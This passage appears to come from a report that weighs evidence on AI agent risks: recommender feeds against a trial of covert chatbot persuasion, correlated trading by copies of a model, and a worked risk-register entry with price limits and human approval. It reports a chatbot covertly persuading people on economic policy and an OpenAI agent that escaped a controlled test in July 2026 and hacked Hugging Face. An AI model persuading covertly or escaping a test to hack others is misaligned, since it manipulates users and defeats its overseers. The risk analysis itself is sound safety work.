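Turning on X's ranking algorithm shifted political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, so someone using feeds to predict the chatbot's covert effect would have expected a larger one. The comparison is rough because the two trials asked about different issues, and because a feed can show politics every day while people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

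Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot its persuasive goal, so their result is evidence about how much harm such a goal does, but not about whether an agent would start persuading people on its own as a means to another goal. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies, though covert persuasion would be hard to spot.

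### When to drop the analogy

The trial by Velez and colleagues should now replace comparisons with recommender feeds as evidence on covert political persuasion by chatbots. The simulations, though artificial, should replace the Flash Crash as evidence on the risk that copies of a model trade alike, because they test that similarity.

Evidence about agents that choose harmful methods should also come from agents. According to The Express Tribune, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigating what that agent was told to do and which limits failed would reveal more about underspecification than studying any feed ranker.

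The older cases are still the best guide to markets themselves. An agent's orders reach the same exchanges as any other program's, so price limits, automatic blocks and trading halts matter just as much. There is no direct evidence yet on what happens when an agent that plans ahead interacts with the same user for years, so the simulated recommenders are still a useful warning.

### A worked risk entry

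A risk register lists what could go wrong in a project, with the evidence and the planned response. A poor entry for the bank would say "The Flash Crash shows that autonomous agents can crash markets" without giving a mechanism or a control. The entry below cites the Flash Crash only for the one point it supports. The bank and its limits are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Copies of the selling agent misread the same news and sell together at poor prices |
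| Past case | On May 6, 2010, a program sold $4.1 billion of futures with no price limit, which probably set off a crash in a nervous market |
| What the case supports | A large automated sale needs a price limit |
| What it does not support | That planning, freedom of method or a shared model makes a crash more likely |
| Direct evidence | Simulated traders that all read the same false commentary made prices much less accurate (Ross and colleagues); no evidence from live markets |
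| Likelihood | Unknown |
| Largest direct loss | $20 million, if all 200 copies sell their $5 million orders at 2 percent below the starting price |
| Controls | Software outside the agent blocks sales more than 2 percent below the starting price, and stops all copies once they have sold $100 million in total, until a person approves more |
| Loss with controls | $2 million before a person has to decide |
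| Next test | Give the copies false news in a simulated market and count how many sell |

The likelihood is unknown because we can't estimate a failure rate for agents from one crash in 2010 or from simulations in which researchers supply false news every round. The bank's own test would show how often the copies fail together when the news is false. To calculate a daily risk, the bank would also need to estimate how often false news gets through.
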